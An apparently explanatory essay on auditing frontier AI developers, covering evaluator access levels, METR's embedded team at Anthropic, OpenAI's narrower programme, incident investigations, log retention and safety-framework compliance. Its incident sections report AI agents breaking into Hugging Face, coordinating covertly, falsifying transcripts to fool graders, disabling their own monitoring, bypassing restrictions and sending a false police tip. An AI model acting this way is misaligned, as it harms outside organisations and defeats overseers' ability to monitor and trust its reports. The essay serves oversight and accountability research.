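With black-box access, an auditor can send questions to a model and read its answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer. For example, the auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or some of the numbers it computed. Seeing the raw chain of thought also counts as grey-box access, because developers often show customers only a summary. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and everything it computes, and can train it further.

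Access to the organisation covers its documents, staff and computing records. The table gives examples of false claims that an auditor could catch or miss with each kind of access.

| Access | Could expose | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | "The model refuses to help plan an attack", if the auditor persuades it to help | "The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it" |
| Grey-box | "The model does not notice our tests", if its chain of thought mentions them | "The model has no hidden trigger", if the auditor never hits on the trigger phrase |
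| White-box | "We removed the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses", if a little extra training brings it back | "We finished our tests before staff used the model" |
| Documents | "We fixed every serious flaw our testers found", if the test reports list flaws that are still open | "Nobody objected to the release", if people objected only in conversation |
| Staff | "Nobody objected to the release", if one of the objectors talks | "Training put no pressure on the chain of thought", if the staff sincerely believe it |
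| Computing records | "We are not training a larger model", if a huge job matches no known project | "Nobody has removed the safeguards from a copy of the model", since that takes little computing power |

An auditor with the weights but no documents could learn a lot about what a model can do, but almost nothing about whether the company followed its own rules. It also matters when the company produced the evidence. METR (2025) read internal documents for its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report. These were harder to slant than the company's answers to its questions, because staff had written them before they knew what METR would ask.

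### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more access than a customer has. An auditor who fails to make a model misbehave by typing questions may have missed the right words. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can calculate how a small change to the question would alter the chance of a harmful answer, and so search for an attack systematically. The auditor can also train the model briefly on a dangerous task. If it becomes good at the task after a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

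Another paper from that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works whatever the model's internal design, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and lets auditors repeat a question as often as they like. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That assumption was reasonable for many earlier systems but is much weaker for a model like Claude Mythos 5.2, which sometimes voices suspicion that it is being tested.

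Developers' own use of their models has also become a bigger concern. They now use their most capable models as agents inside the company before customers get access, so outsiders can't even query them without permission. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered hacking, scheming, long autonomous tasks and planning for laboratory work. Such tests let outsiders examine a model before its release, but they don't show how the company uses and monitors it internally.

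### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to fill this gap with a pilot study of four developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of AI agents inside these companies starting a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents.

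METR organised the evidence under means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). It concluded that in February and March 2026 internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one that would be very hard to stop, but METR expected such a deployment to become substantially more plausible within months.

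In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. The report also describes how confidentiality shaped the text. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

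Any company could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew, perhaps because METR had found something embarrassing. The four that stayed could remove facts or have METR report them without naming the company. METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

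Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research uses the term "evidence-laundering" for cases where a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report does not state, though he does not mean this as a criticism. If a report states the facts, readers have to trust only that the assessor is not lying, but if it says only that private evidence looks fine, they also have to trust the assessor's judgement. Shlegeris thinks the Frontier Risk Report does this only slightly, mainly by withholding names. He adds that companies have more reason to withhold information when a report makes them easy to compare.

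METR's compromise probably got it more information than a ranking would have. The compromise works well for a reader who wants to know how worried to be about the industry, but it is much less useful to a regulator or customer who needs to know which company has the weakest monitoring.

### METR's six evaluators at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

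Anthropic's evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share relevant details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter a great deal because, for example, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make its chain of thought less useful for monitoring. The exception for legal material could also grow if the company routed awkward investigations through its lawyers.

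METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Only METR has these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. The table compares them with the terms OpenAI gave Apollo Research a month later.

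| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | What a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly dispute |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
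| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Accenture, which Anthropic pays for its work, also has more limited rights than METR.

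The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely meet these proposals, but how well they work will depend on how strictly the company interprets the redaction categories and whether METR is willing to complain publicly when it disagrees.

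### OpenAI's narrower programme

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire is more restrictive. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of evaluators, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes several limits on what OpenAI's outside assessors can see. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. For its study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, METR will get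 samples of saved model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. That proposal would ideally have given evaluators about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who works at OpenAI, said the evaluators would get access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use.

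A narrow assignment has advantages when the question is clear. Apollo may not need all of the company's messages to judge whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers. But it would need access to something like them to discover a problem nobody had thought to include in its assignment.

Google DeepMind's double-blind test in August protected both sides' secrets well, but it gave the outside evaluators only black-box access.

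### What evaluators have found from the inside

METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, and that AI caused much of the acceleration.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and reviewed other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An outsider with only black-box access could not have reached this conclusion, because the conclusion depends on how the company's staff work. This is good evidence that auditors need access to the organisation. However, Anthropic's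 redactions stopped METR from publishing its more detailed estimates.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that this work was separate from the employee-level arrangement announced in October. The latest entries about Anthropic in METR's *Updates*, from October 20 and November 5, are reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and neither includes a finding credited to the team of six. It is too early to judge what that team adds.

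Evaluators have also found flaws when companies let them attack internal systems. METR and Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents during three weeks there in the summer, and METR's earlier exercise at Anthropic had a similar result. Neither team could have tested these systems without inside access.

Deep access was less clearly decisive in another case. In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated AI research. METR had expected Anthropic to improve the argument, and took those changes into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It still thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its sample size, question wording and framing. A competent reader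 could have spotted flaws like these without deep access if Anthropic had published the survey's methods in enough detail.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers have understandable reasons to limit access. The facts that matter most for judging a risk can also be the most valuable to a competitor. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. McCandlish also argued on safety grounds that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could show others how to go faster.

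The need to protect secrets is a stronger argument against publishing them than against showing them to an auditor. Casper and colleagues suggested giving auditors access to a model through a restricted connection or at a secure site, without letting them copy the weights. During the summer exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators worked under escort on company devices that never left the premises, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic's six evaluators have signed binding agreements, and they can't share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

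An evaluator can still lose material that it keeps on its own computers. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Its precautions include approved devices, a list of programs allowed to run on them, and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to work on (METR, 2026). The most sensitive material should still stay at the developer's offices, because an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is a particularly attractive target. Giving six more people access there adds little to the risk already posed by the employees who have it.

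Redactions are a harder problem because they hide evidence from readers even if nothing leaks. In its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the redacted text with the original and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them. This helps readers who trust METR. OpenAI's summer exercise gave readers much less information. The evaluators wrote a 61-page private report, published a broad summary and could not disclose OpenAI's redactions. Anthropic's October terms are an improvement because when redactions are visible, readers can at least see where information is missing. In some cases METR could also publish a range or a lower limit instead of an exact figure.

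### Too much material for six people

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee. They have to keep up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, so they will miss some things. In his experience of security audits, a small team finds real problems in the areas it examines, and readers then take this as assurance about the areas it didn't.

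Researchers have already run into this limit. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, three people had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

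More staff would help, and METR has money to hire them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But few people have the necessary skills, and even a team of sixty could not read everything a frontier developer's agents produce.

Evaluators can do better by choosing what to read. They can start from a claim and ask for the records that would disprove it. They can also ask employees where the problems are, which is often much faster than searching for them. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Six evaluators who can talk to anyone may well find more than twenty who can talk only to people on a list. OpenAI's rule that staff need approval before substantive conversations with Apollo is therefore more limiting than it first appears, because it slows down the easiest way to search a very large company.

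### Resident examiners and the company's outlook

Evaluators who spend months working inside a developer may come to see things as its staff do, even if nobody pressures them. They depend on those staff to explain unfamiliar systems, and they hear the company's reasons for each decision more often than anyone else's objections. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report, including which redactions it challenged.

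Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, and the differences are large. Bank examiners work for the state, the bank can't turn them away, and their agencies can order it to change. Krell adds that large banks have teams of rotating examiners and decades of experience with the process.

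METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, whereas theirs are mostly confidential by law. But redactions are also more damaging to METR, because it has to rely mainly on persuading the company or informing people outside it, while a regulator can act on a finding that the public never sees.

Resident examiners have sometimes failed despite their greater powers. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made by its London office, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about those trades out of its routine reports to its regulator. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia. He found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to voice disagreement.

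These failures suggest some precautions, though they don't show that the banks would have been safer without resident examiners, since the problems that examiners prevented are hard to count. Evaluators could rotate, and could write down their main doubts before they enter the company, so that they notice if they later drop one without new evidence. Someone who works elsewhere could also challenge their draft. Anthropic's strict separation between the six evaluators and the rest of METR makes this last precaution harder, because the colleagues best qualified to criticise the draft can't see the evidence behind it.

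### Testing whether deeper access finds more

A list of problems that embedded evaluators found is weak evidence that auditors need deep access, because the evaluators might have found some of the same problems with less access. A fair test has to give different teams different levels of access to the same system.

Anthropic published a small experiment of this kind in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but one failure could be bad luck, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

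Developers and evaluators could run larger versions. A developer could plant several known faults in a test copy of its systems, such as a model with a hidden trigger, an approval dated after a release and a broken monitor. Teams with black-box, white-box and organisational access would then search for them, and the developer would count the faults and false alarms each team reported. If the teams with more access found no more faults in the same time, the case for granting that access would be much weaker.

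Evaluators could also use ordinary audits to learn how much access they need. They would record their conclusions and confidence after testing the model, again after seeing its internals, and again after reading documents and interviewing staff. For each important finding, they would note the least access that would have been enough to reach it. They would have to publish the cases in which extra access changed nothing as well as those in which it helped.

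METR tentatively plans to repeat the four-company study in late 2026, while its six embedded evaluators continue at Anthropic. If the study team and the embedded evaluators assess some of the same claims about Anthropic without sharing evidence, METR could compare their answers to see what the embedded team's extra access revealed.

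## Whether company records are complete enough to reconstruct events

Even evaluators with the same access as employees can't reconstruct an event that left no trace. In 2026, AI agents broke into or misused the systems of several outside organisations. These incidents provide some evidence on whether developers' records are good enough to show what happened.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises, some of which turned out to have no valid solution. It intended the agents to work alone, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

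OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they agreed terms on July 29. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose the dates. The three investigators could examine the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment, but could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that METR's work covered little more than the week of the attack, although the whole episode lasted about two months.

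The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

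OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested this selection by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. This larger set came from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

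METR repeated its test on the larger collection with 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them, only the likely agent for six, and nothing for one. From this it estimated that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, as much as 13% could be missing, but a separate estimate of the activity lost when agents' computers reset gave a similar result.

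The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the level of confidence. METR discovered only after receiving them that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had stopped at its first selection, the published report would have left this out, and readers would have had no way to notice.

### What the investigators could establish

METR reconstructed the main events from July 8, when the board appeared, to July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. It showed how agents divided up the work and how some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but usually carried on. An automated search of every transcript found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did so.

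The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate these from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When METR tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at once early on July 12. It also had to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what happened before July 6, when the company replaced the software that hosted an earlier message board. The change erased the old messages from the live system. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the change.

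METR's report has no list of recommendations. In a separate proposal in July, METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. METR also wanted investigators to ask whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The terms agreed with OpenAI excluded all three questions.

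### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. A week later it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. In the tests, which came from an outside partner, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

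That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth break-in, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it found the overlooked transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. As in METR's first review, Anthropic found its mistake only while preparing an answer for outsiders.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

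METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Under the initial eight-week agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information. These terms are broader than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's latest published reviews of Anthropic cover the August risk report, not the incidents.

On October 9, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

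### Delays in noticing and telling

The table shows how long some of these incidents took to become known. It also includes an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which Information Age covers in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Philadelphia case, in which a Claude model sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder, comes from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

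| Incident | When it happened | What happened later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 | 9 days from the first breach |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic first reported | April | Anthropic published its report on July 30 | At least 3 months |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August | At least 6 months |
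| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | At least 2 months |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Anthropic detected and reported it | About 2 months |

The Philadelphia police marked the tip as spam, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Both still criticised the companies, the police for the delay and the prime minister for the incident itself. A more harmful action could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

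Missing records do not explain the delay at OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident shows that agents left their first message in the shared software on May 12. On about May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the software as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to test agents using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software. OpenAI made some repairs, and the tests resumed two days later.

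OpenAI acknowledges in hindsight that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. In this case, better logs would have helped less than a rule requiring staff to stop a test when agents left their permitted area.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files its agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack. The two companies could identify the attacker only after comparing their records.

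### Events that nobody logged

METR's records of what the agents did were incomplete. When an agent's computer reset, the latest part of its transcript was lost, along with the agent's memory of it. One agent later found messages it did not remember sending. METR estimates that these resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts ended early, and some agents exchanged files through outside services that the copy of the board did not cover.

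These gaps are small enough that METR's main account is probably right. They matter more for claims that something never happened. For example, METR found no agent that had successfully rewritten its past transcript, but a successful attempt might have erased the evidence that it happened.

### Logs that the agents could change

Some agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked out how to make a transcript misreport their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had done this. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler changes, which would have been harder to spot. A hash chain would not have helped, because these entries were already false when the system recorded them.

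In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The graders and monitors may read a different log from the one METR received, or OpenAI's review may have missed the changes METR found. It matters which is true because OpenAI relies on those monitors to detect future incidents.

The record of the message board may also be incomplete. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it, so they could have changed or deleted messages. METR considers it unlikely that they changed anything important, because it saw no successful deletion and the agents had little reason to try.

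In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the company's monitoring of their own work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### More than people can read

Many of the 1,300 transcripts METR received were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. A person reading day and night at an ordinary speed would need about six days to finish a transcript of three million tokens, and 22 years to finish all 1,300 if they were all that long.

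The AI agents that did most of METR's reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified transcripts missed one by the agent that had started the message board.

The AI readers also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another AI reader to check the summary, it replied that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous". METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for the analysis and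 could not rule out that it had lied.

METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without this help. But its counts of what agents wanted or considered deserve less confidence than facts it could confirm from two records, such as which agent sent a particular message.

### When a model's stated reasons mislead

Even a complete and unaltered transcript may not show why a model acted as it did. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the internet around it was a simulation. The company later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

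In the clearest example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from points in its transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed parts of the evidence to separate copies of the model that lacked the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

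Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The experiments support this conclusion better than the transcript alone does, but they show how the model tends to behave and can't prove what caused the original actions. Anthropic also tested new monitors that review a transcript afterwards, partly by reading the model's reasoning. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

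METR could not run similar experiments at OpenAI because it had no access to the main model. To find out why an agent acted as it did, investigators may need a working copy of the model and its test environment as well as the logs. Keeping that copy usable makes it less secure, and OpenAI had encrypted and restricted the model because of the model's actions.

### Separate custody and cross-checks

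The most direct protection against altered logs is to record an agent's actions on a system that the agent cannot reach and that is run by staff who do not test the agent. OpenAI plans to put more sensors on the machines that host its agents, which would provide part of such a record. The sensor data would still need separate storage, because the agents in July gained control of machines beyond their own.

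A developer could also send its logs to an outside organisation, but attackers have already targeted METR, so sending only the logs' hashes would be safer.

METR found gaps in its transcripts by comparing them with the message board. In one case, a program that an agent had started sent a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, so the agent's computer was evidently still running. Computing records that list every agent the company launched and the hours its computer ran would reveal other transcripts that were missing or ended too soon, though not what the agents did in the missing hours. Developers may resist sharing these records because they show how much computing power each company gives its agents, and OpenAI removed some quantities from METR's report to protect intellectual property.

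### Automated review

Software can check far more activity than people can, and can do so before the harm is complete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

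OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company designed the system after learning what the attack looked like. The rule about pausing may be more valuable than the earlier warning, given what happened after the alarm in June.

Automated review also creates work for people. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed for Anthropic, staff would have had 920 false alarms to read. A company could reduce that number by raising the threshold for an alert, at the risk of missing a less obvious incident. The company should also have some monitors judge an agent's actions without seeing its reasoning, so that a persuasive explanation cannot mislead all of them.

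### How long to keep records

Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems, might have lost the evidence before anyone looked. The incidents of 2026 suggest that companies should keep records of agents with access to outside systems for at least a year.

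Storing text is cheap. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged one megabyte each, they would take up 481 terabytes and cost about $12,000 a month to store at $25 per terabyte. Saving the full state of each agent's computer would take far more space, so a company might do that only for serious incidents. Analysis costs much more. METR used $400,000 worth of model access, or roughly $300 for each transcript it reviewed.

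Privacy is a stronger reason to limit retention. An agent that works for customers may record their emails, medical details or unpublished code, and the longer a developer keeps these records, the more data a thief could steal. Developers could delete customer content sooner than test transcripts and keep only hashes of it. But test transcripts can also contain private material, as they did after the agents took data and passwords from Hugging Face.

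Evidence left in place after an incident can help the next attacker. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the shared software and used them to regain administrator control. So before restarting tests after an incident, a company needs to cancel any stolen keys and move the evidence to encrypted storage that its agents cannot reach.

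## What an audit measures a company against

A complete record shows what a company did, but an auditor also needs something to compare it with, such as the company's own safety framework, a law, a technical standard or an expert's view of what is safe. Auditors using different benchmarks can reach opposite verdicts on the same facts.

### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An auditor can ask whether a company did what it said it would do (compliance), whether those commitments are strict enough (adequacy), and whether the resulting system is safe. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

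A clause in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards when OpenAI uses a model with "High" cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". That month The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that the safeguards against a model going rogue appeared to be missing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the wording of its safety framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. Model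 Republic points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability.

OpenAI broke its own rule, as the Midas Project reads it. OpenAI reads the rule as covering only models with a particular ability. The company could not reliably measure that ability, so an auditor could not have confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading could still call the clause inadequate, because staff would not know when they needed the safeguards.

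Yet the model may have been safe. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level, and treated it that way as a precaution. Conversely, a company might install every safeguard its framework requires and still release a dangerous model because the safeguards don't work.

In July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same clause, after its models broke into Hugging Face. But the framework does sometimes slow the company down. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra until it could strengthen its security controls, according to Fortune (2026).

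### GovAI's third-party compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes voluntary reviews in which outsiders would check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Other reviewers would judge whether the framework is adequate. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

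A company that wants a review has six decisions to make, and Homewood and colleagues suggest three sets of answers.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists |
| What they see | Organisation charts, board minutes and public statements | Also internal reports, records of procedures and staff interviews | Also everyday messages, system logs and technical tests |
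| How they check | Grade the framework as written | Use a short list of specific controls | Use a full list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What happens after a breach | No delays | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

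They suggest pairing firms because no single kind of firm has all the necessary skills. The accountants know how to check compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience of checking compliance. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, went further, telling Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

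A minimalist review would give outsiders almost no reason to trust the company more, because the reviewer would see few records of what staff did and the public would learn only that the review had happened. The review could still help a board that has never checked whether staff follow the framework.

### What a reviewer does with vague wording

Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague to check as written. For example, Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards, a promise it could keep without consulting anyone.

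Homewood and colleagues' main remedy is to translate each promise into an objective and then into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. They take as an example the objective of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after the model's release. The reviewer might check whether the company has:

- named two people to monitor the safety case
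- given the on-call engineer a procedure for escalating incidents
- set up a way for product managers to sort through user feedback
- reviewed the threats every quarter
- held a meeting about the safety case after each release

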